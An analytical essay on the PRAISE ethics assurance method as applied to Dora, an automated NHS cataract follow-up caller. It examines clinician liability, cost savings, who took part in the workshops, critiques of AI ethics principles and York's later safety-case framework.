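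A consultant may discharge a patient because a nurse has phoned and found nothing wrong. The consultant didn't hear that call either, but the nurse is a trained professional who answers for her own mistakes. When Dora mishears a patient, nobody on the hospital's end of the call can be at fault, so people looking for someone to blame may turn to whoever read the report. In 2023 it was not clear that clinicians wouldn't be blamed for errors they had no way to detect. If it had been, they could reasonably have accepted that nobody asked them about Dora.

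### York's simulations and the National Commission

York researchers later studied how clinicians work with AI, with funding from the MPS Foundation, a charity linked to the Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on mock consultations between practising NHS clinicians and actors playing patients. The clinicians had to decide whether to start a diabetic patient on insulin, or whether to advise a caesarean section. The "AI" was a mock-up that worked in six ways, from only displaying information to recommending a treatment. In one of these, the tool dealt with the patient outside the consulting room and the clinician later approved or vetoed the result, which is close to what happens with Dora. Other clinicians then read the transcripts and judged whether the decisions were appropriate,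 which is similar to the question a court would consider under the Bolam test.

Clinicians and actors both worried about what happens when the tool and the clinician disagree, and all of them thought the clinician would be liable whatever happened. They could be wrong about the law, but their expectation matters because clinicians who think they will be blamed may refuse to use a tool. The researchers call the "off" switch the greatest threat to the adoption of AI in healthcare. Surgeons can refuse Dora more quietly by not listing their patients. Higham and colleagues suspect that surgeons underused Dora in its first months because they didn't yet know how patients would respond, but nobody asked whether they were also worried about liability.

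In November 2025, members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed that unclear liability was "a significant blocker" to adoption, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026). Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, reported that the people and organisations who gave evidence to the commission largely agreed that accountability should not rest with a single person or institution.

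The Commission's recommendations of September 2026 follow that view. HTN, a health technology news service, gives the most useful account of them for clinicians in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The Commission wants manufacturers, hospitals, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturers and hospitals should state which risk controls each side will maintain, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". The health department should bring organisations together so that patients who receive poor care can get redress. Dora was a Class I device in 2023. The Commission found that many AI products are self-declared as Class I, which leaves their risks and benefits poorly understood, and that some may need outside scrutiny before hospitals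 use them.

A better contract would settle who maintains which safeguards, and possibly who bears the cost when they fail. It would not stop a patient from suing over a doctor's decision. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection therefore welcomed the National Commission's recognition of the liability-sink problem but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on product liability law, as quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. The Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law in England and Wales, is reviewing product liability law separately, and Medical Protection expected a public consultation in the second half of 2026. The National Commission's recommendations are not binding, and the government had not yet responded to them when MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026)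 appeared.

### What hospitals and Ufonia gain

The gains to hospitals are easier to show because some have been measured in money. Kaas and colleagues cite an economic report by Mamta Bajre and Julie Hart, who compared 92 follow-ups by Dora with 97 standard ones and found a saving of about £2,550, or roughly £28 for each Dora patient. A later analysis put the saving in staff costs at £35.18 per patient. Bajre, Lim and colleagues (2023) presented it at a conference as *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Telemedicine for Cost-Effective Cataract Surgery Follow-up at NHS*, and Meinert and colleagues published the details with the accuracy trial. The later analysis also compares 92 Dora patients with 97 others, so the two figures are probably different estimates from the same patients.

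| Staff cost at the London hospital | Standard follow-up | Follow-up with Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 97 | 92 |
| Face-to-face appointments | 97 | about 11 |
| Ten-minute calls by a nurse | none | 55 |
| Average staff cost per patient | £46.96 | £11.78 |

The calculation assumes that a face-to-face appointment takes 30 minutes. It leaves out what the hospital pays for Dora, so a hospital that paid more than about £35.18 per patient would lose money. The published table also has no entry for the time clinicians spend reading Dora's reports. Bajre and colleagues concluded that Dora was "cost-effective", but they compared only staff costs, and such a conclusion normally requires comparing all the relevant costs and patients' health. One of them, Nick de Pennington, is a director and shareholder of Ufonia.

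The saving also depends on Dora replacing a face-to-face appointment. Buckinghamshire already followed patients up by phone, and at the trial's prices a nurse's call costs £10.33. Dora made 37 of 92 such calls unnecessary, so the saving there would be about £4 per patient before paying Ufonia. For the Oxford patients who would otherwise have had no hospital follow-up, Dora adds work. Higham and colleagues say a formal economic evaluation is under way.

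These savings are also hard to count alongside the benefits to clinicians, because the hospital's financial gain and the clinicians' time for skilled work both come from the same hours. On the trial's assumptions, Dora saved about 31 hours of staff time over 92 patients. If the hospital spends those hours on more routine appointments, it gains financially, but the clinicians get no extra time for skilled work.

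Kaas and colleagues also expected hospitals to manage their workforce better, make care more consistent, meet performance targets and gain some prestige. The risks to hospitals include difficulty connecting Dora to their computer systems, and too many referrals, which would reduce the savings. *An economic analysis of postoperative cataract consultation using remote self-assessment*, which concerns a different system, also warns that telemedicine sometimes adds to staff workload. Hospitals also risk financial losses, legal uncertainty under a patchwork of rules, and damage to their reputation if a few unhappy patients complain loudly.

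Ufonia could make a profit and build a reputation as one of the first companies in its market. But Dora may not be profitable, and the law on such products is unsettled. News of a few bad experiences could spread quickly and harm the company's reputation. Its staff could also mishandle sensitive patient information.

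## How the team judged fairness, and who took part

After listing the benefits, risks and limits on autonomy for each group, Kaas and colleagues used the last of four workshops to decide whether Dora treated the groups fairly. The main participants were the six authors. They also thank James Godwin and Nick de Pennington, a director of Ufonia, for their early involvement, and name no other participants.

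The workshops were semi-structured discussions with an agenda based on PRAISE's breakdown of claims. Each workshop covered different parts of the breakdown, probably benefits and harms first, then autonomy, transparency and justice. The authors report joint conclusions but not who disagreed or how they settled disagreements.

The transparency workshop came before the justice workshop so that the judgement about fairness would not rest on conjecture. Participants reviewed their earlier claims, stated the assumptions behind them and looked for evidence. They had assumed, for example, that clinicians benefit from having one less routine task to do. The evidence they gathered included the patient acceptability survey, the economic report and a sustainability report, although they had excluded environmental harm from the study to limit its scope.

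However, stating an assumption doesn't test it. Kaas and colleagues also report no findings on whether people can see how a system reaches its output, which is the other part of PRAISE's transparency argument.

### Problematic role combinations

The justice workshop began with a check that Porter and colleagues adapted from Sven Ove Hansson's work on the ethics of risk. It has three rules:

- No group may bear risk and get no benefit.
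- A group that bears risk and gets only a minimal benefit must receive compensation.
- Nobody in direct contact with the system may have their autonomy unduly constrained.

In Porter and colleagues' robot-taxi example, the service would break the first rule if human taxi drivers lost work and got nothing in return, so the operator might have to retrain them or find them other jobs. PRAISE comes closest to a veto when a team can't remove a problematic combination, because deploying the system would then not be ethically acceptable.

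Kaas and colleagues concluded that problematic combinations "do not clearly arise" from the use of Dora. They assumed that their earlier analysis was correct and that the constraints on patients' and clinicians' autonomy were not "undue" or "intolerable".

The first assumption is doubtful for clinicians. If a hospital fills the time Dora saves with more routine clinics, clinicians may carry the risk of blame and get little or nothing in return, which the first two rules forbid. The check could therefore give different results at two hospitals that use the same software. It also treats patients as one group, so it can miss a patient who struggles through the call and gains little when most others benefit.

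The second assumption is a bigger problem because it makes the reasoning about the third rule circular. The team concluded that nobody's autonomy was unduly constrained by assuming that the constraints were not undue.

Porter and colleagues expected a team to deal with severe constraints in the autonomy argument and to reconsider unclear ones at the justice stage. The Dora team left open whether the constraints were "undue" in the autonomy argument, then assumed at the justice stage that they were not. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge this and list the meaning of "undue" among the problems that still need work.

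The choice of definition for "undue" would change the result. Suppose a constraint is undue if removing it would burden other people much less than keeping it burdens the person who bears it, which seems close to the spirit of Scanlon's test. Failing to warn patients that a machine will phone them would then be undue, because warning them takes little effort. A clinician's inability to listen to 80 simultaneous calls probably would not be, because removing that constraint would defeat Dora's purpose. But if "undue" means "worse than usual in the NHS", both constraints might be acceptable. Kaas and colleagues lean towards the comparison with usual practice but do not adopt it as a definition.

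The team considered whether Dora might entrench existing inequalities. It identified two groups at risk, frontline clinicians, who could become moral crumple zones, and the patients whom Dora serves poorly. In the summary table, the justice entries for hospitals and Ufonia are blank. The authors explain that they had identified no inequalities affecting these two, though some might exist. The Ufonia employees in the room apparently didn't steer the discussion towards their company's grievances, which is some evidence that the developer's interests did not dominate.

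### Reflective equilibrium and the proposed changes

The last step was to look for changes that would make the arrangement fair. PRAISE uses a procedure inspired by the one John Rawls used to work out general principles of justice. Participants go back and forth among ethical principles, practical or legal facts, and their own judgements about the case, making adjustments until nobody wants any more, a point called reflective equilibrium.

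For example, a participant might think it wrong to blame a nurse for an answer that Dora misheard. This judgement is supported by the principle that people should not be held responsible for things they can't control. But the law may still let a patient sue over the nurse's decision. Since the group can't change the law, it might propose that the hospital's operating procedure state who is responsible for checking the recording.

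The team thought a veil of ignorance was unrealistic, so it followed PRAISE and gave participants the shared goal of finding an outcome acceptable to all the groups. A shared goal works best when each group is there to say what it could not accept. Most groups were missing, so the participants still had to imagine the absent groups' objections, which is much of what the veil would have required.

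Kaas and colleagues proposed these changes:

| Proposed change | Whom it would help | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a human call, or a number to ring with concerns | Patients with complicated needs or who are socially isolated | Not stated |
| Reinvest some of the gains in people and infrastructure | The same patients | Hospitals, Ufonia or both |
| Clarify who is responsible and accountable, and give clinicians support and training opportunities | Frontline clinicians | Hospitals |
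| Build in ways to opt out that don't depend on technology | Not stated | Not stated |
| Change how people receive information about Dora | Patients and clinicians | Hospitals |
| Press for clearer law on the use of AI in care | Patients and clinicians | Hospitals, Ufonia or both |

Some of these proposals are easy to support. A contact number would help worried patients and put little burden on anyone, although someone would have to answer the calls. Hospitals would have to decide how many calls from a person they could afford to offer. The proposal to "reinvest some of the gains" is too vague to check because it gives no amount.

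The team assigned none of the changes to Ufonia alone. Most of the clearly assigned work falls to hospitals, whose managers were not in the workshops to say what was feasible. The team thought that structural factors, such as the law, might also have to change to leave no group with a reasonable objection to Dora. The procedure therefore produced a list of changes but not yet an arrangement that everyone could accept.

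### Comparing things with no common unit

Even with an agreed definition of "undue", the team would have had to weigh benefits, risks and constraints on autonomy against each other without a common numerical scale. Kaas and colleagues call this the problem of incommensurability. A hospital can count its savings in pounds. Health economists can measure some effects on patients in quality-adjusted life years, which combine length and quality of life, but neither scale measures a clinician's control over a call.

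If a hospital slowed Dora down so that a clinician could listen to every call and step in, the clinician would gain control, and patients whose answers Dora misheard would be safer. But the hospital would lose the time Dora had saved, and other patients might wait longer for their calls. More data on Dora could show how much longer they would wait and how many mistakes the clinician would catch, but people would still have to judge how long a wait the clinician's control is worth.

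PRAISE's separate matrices don't solve this problem, since they leave the comparison to the people in the final discussion. People often make reasonable choices without a common scale, so the exercise isn't hopeless. But without one, the result depends heavily on who takes part, and Kaas and colleagues say that all the affected groups should help decide how to make such comparisons.

### Who was missing

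Porter and colleagues wanted the people affected to help complete and check each ethics assurance case, although researchers had fixed the template beforehand. They wanted the final discussion to include a multidisciplinary team and the affected groups or their trusted representatives, with the most vulnerable adequately represented. They also recommended that an independent party, such as an ethicist, keep the discussion focused on an outcome everyone could accept. They warned that without these safeguards, the justice argument could become "a forum to prioritise dominant interests".

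The Dora workshops brought together several disciplines, but nobody took part as a representative of patients, and some participants had ties to the company or the method. Higham and Lim, the ophthalmologists from the accuracy trial, could draw on clinical experience, but they worked for Ufonia. The York researchers were independent of the company, and the study's acknowledged funding came from a York programme with Lloyd's Register Foundation and from a public research council. The researchers were less independent of the method, since Kaas, Porter and Habli had helped to write PRAISE.

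The absence of a patient representative affected the substance of the study. The team's argument about consent depends on whether people know they can refuse Dora's call and what they expect to happen if they do, and a representative could have told the team both.

Kaas and colleagues acknowledged the problem when they assessed their own work against four standards of responsible research: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. They thought they had done well at anticipating problems and examining their own assumptions. They left inclusion to later workshops with patient representatives, frontline clinicians, managers, regulators and the technical team, and already had ethics approval to record participants' views.

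No results from these later workshops appear to have been published. In August 2026, the University of York's *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* page still listed the 2023 paper as its only example of "PRAISE in action".

Christopher Burr and David Leslie had proposed a more participatory method in *Ethical assurance* (2022). *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "bottom-up" alternative to PRAISE. Porter and colleagues define bottom-up methods as those in which the people directly affected help to design the argument's structure as well as fill it in. Patients could then add a question that the researchers had not thought of, such as whether they can prove that an automated call is genuine.

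Burr and Leslie's approach also influenced the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance (TEA) platform, a free, open-source tool from the Alan Turing Institute and York. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team uses the platform to link a goal, such as fairness, to more specific claims, and those claims to evidence. Teams can choose their own principles and share the finished argument. Kaas, Porter and Habli were among the report's authors.

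Burr and colleagues want outsiders to be able to challenge these arguments, partly to prevent "ethics-washing", in which an organisation selects evidence that makes it look good. Outsiders can't properly challenge the argument for Dora, because the paper summarises selected results and does not set out the three completed matrices.

The platform's development was less inclusive than the theory. Its three workshops in 2023 involved regulators and policymakers, practitioners such as software developers and managers, and academic researchers. The University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024) lists NHS England, the Care Quality Commission and the Law Society among the bodies represented. None of the workshops was for patients, who still need to be invited even when an open tool makes it easier for them to take part.

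### How well PRAISE worked

Porter and colleagues had named in advance the signs that PRAISE is effective: teams find it workable, it brings existing safety work under one framework, it reveals ethical problems that other methods would not clearly show, and it leads to concrete changes that make a system's effects fairer.

With help from PRAISE's inventors, participants in the Dora study worked through the method's questions for a real product in only four workshops. The study doesn't show that others could do this without that help. The participants found the method challenging and left several entries without a measure or a threshold. They don't report how many hours the work took, which a hospital would want to know before trying the method.

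It is harder to judge whether PRAISE revealed something new. Kaas and colleagues say it brought out problems they might otherwise have missed or underplayed, above all the position of frontline clinicians. The NHS standards that applied to Dora concern clinical safety, so a team following them would not naturally ask whether doctors had agreed to work with the system. But Habli and Porter had published a paper on accountability for clinical AI with Tom Lawton in 2020, and their work on liability sinks was available as a preprint, so they may have brought this concern to the workshops themselves. A better test would be to have two similar teams assess the same system, one using PRAISE and the other an ordinary safety review, and compare what they found.

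The team found responsibility a pressing problem, but PRAISE leaves it out. In the Dora study it came up only indirectly, as a legal risk to clinicians and a consequence of their limited control. A team could fill in all three matrices without saying who must answer for a missed complication. Clearer responsibility was one of the study's main proposals, which is a good reason to write the separate argument that Porter and colleagues had imagined.

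The study produced concrete proposals, but by Porter and colleagues' standard, the changes should also make the system's effects fairer. Kaas and colleagues could not show this in an interim paper, and no later publication appears to report that a hospital changed how it used Dora because of the workshops.

### Are ethical principles useless?

Munn (2022) argued in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless. Porter and colleagues tried to answer these three charges, and the Dora study allows a better assessment of them.

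Munn used "meaningless" to mean that companies can define words such as "justice" to suit "product features and business goals that have already been decided". PRAISE mostly avoids this, except with the word "undue". The team compared Dora with normal NHS practice, and so came close to letting existing arrangements set the ethical standard, as Munn had feared. However, the team drew attention to the vagueness, which a company that wanted to exploit it would have been unlikely to do.

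The charge of isolation is better supported in general than in this case. Munn cites an experiment in which telling software developers to consider a professional code of ethics had no discernible effect on what they did. In interviews at five companies, every respondent said their AI development did not take ethics into account. Practitioners in the TEA workshops similarly told Burr and colleagues that ethical reflection usually starts only after someone has identified a specific risk or harm.

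At Ufonia, by contrast, employees spent four workshops on the ethics of their own product and used evidence from real patients. Higham and Lim later worked with Habli on tests of Dora's safety. The workshops also revealed gaps in the company's evidence, including the lack of a measure of psychological effects and a way to evaluate consent. This weakens Munn's further claim that principles divert effort from more useful work.

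It's less clear how far the discussion spread within Ufonia, since the technical team was among the groups left for later. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026), a study of 70 ethics workshops, describes a team that eventually shelved its workshop's formal outputs, though a presentation and an internal website remained and kept the discussion going. This is only one case, but it suggests that a written argument can matter less than whether colleagues keep talking about it.

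Munn's strongest criticism is that AI ethics work lacks enforcement power. One of his examples is an outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI work. The council had no power to stop a project. The Dora workshops couldn't have stopped the project either, even if they had found a problematic role combination that they couldn't remove. Porter and colleagues look to regulators in their reply, so someone else would have to supply the remedy.

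### PRAISE in York's later work

York has since built PRAISE into a larger framework, the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") Argument. Habli and colleagues put PRAISE's ethics argument at the top. Below it, a system safety argument covers the whole product and its setting. Further arguments cover the AI models inside the product, with one template for models trained for a single purpose and another for general-purpose models. A reader should be able to trace a risk of harm from the ethical claims down to the tests on a model and its training data.

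The 2023 version of Dora would have needed an argument for the models that interpreted patients' answers and chose replies. The current version, which uses large language models, would also need a general-purpose argument.

The framework's worked examples are better for its technical parts than for its ethical part. In one technical example, researchers retrained a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It then recommended sudden large changes in a drug's dose in 8% of cases, down from 35%, compared with 3% for clinicians. The ethics example shows how a team could turn concerns such as privacy and dignity into rules for a robot that helps people get dressed, but it doesn't measure whether anyone is treated more fairly as a result.

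None of the worked examples is about Dora. Habli and colleagues say that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and they call urgently for more case studies. They also report critics' complaint that little robust evidence shows safety cases work as a regulatory tool, despite decades of use in industry. PRAISE has the same weakness and a much shorter track record.

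When a team has to justify a trade-off, Habli and colleagues would also accept regulators as representatives of the people affected. Regulators are easier to recruit than patients and better placed to check technical evidence. But they can't say from experience how lonely a call can feel, so they would fill only part of the gap in the Dora workshops.

In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) build on the BIG Argument to address companies that put other developers' general-purpose models into safety-critical products. Their examples include clinical conversational assistants, the kind of product Dora has become.
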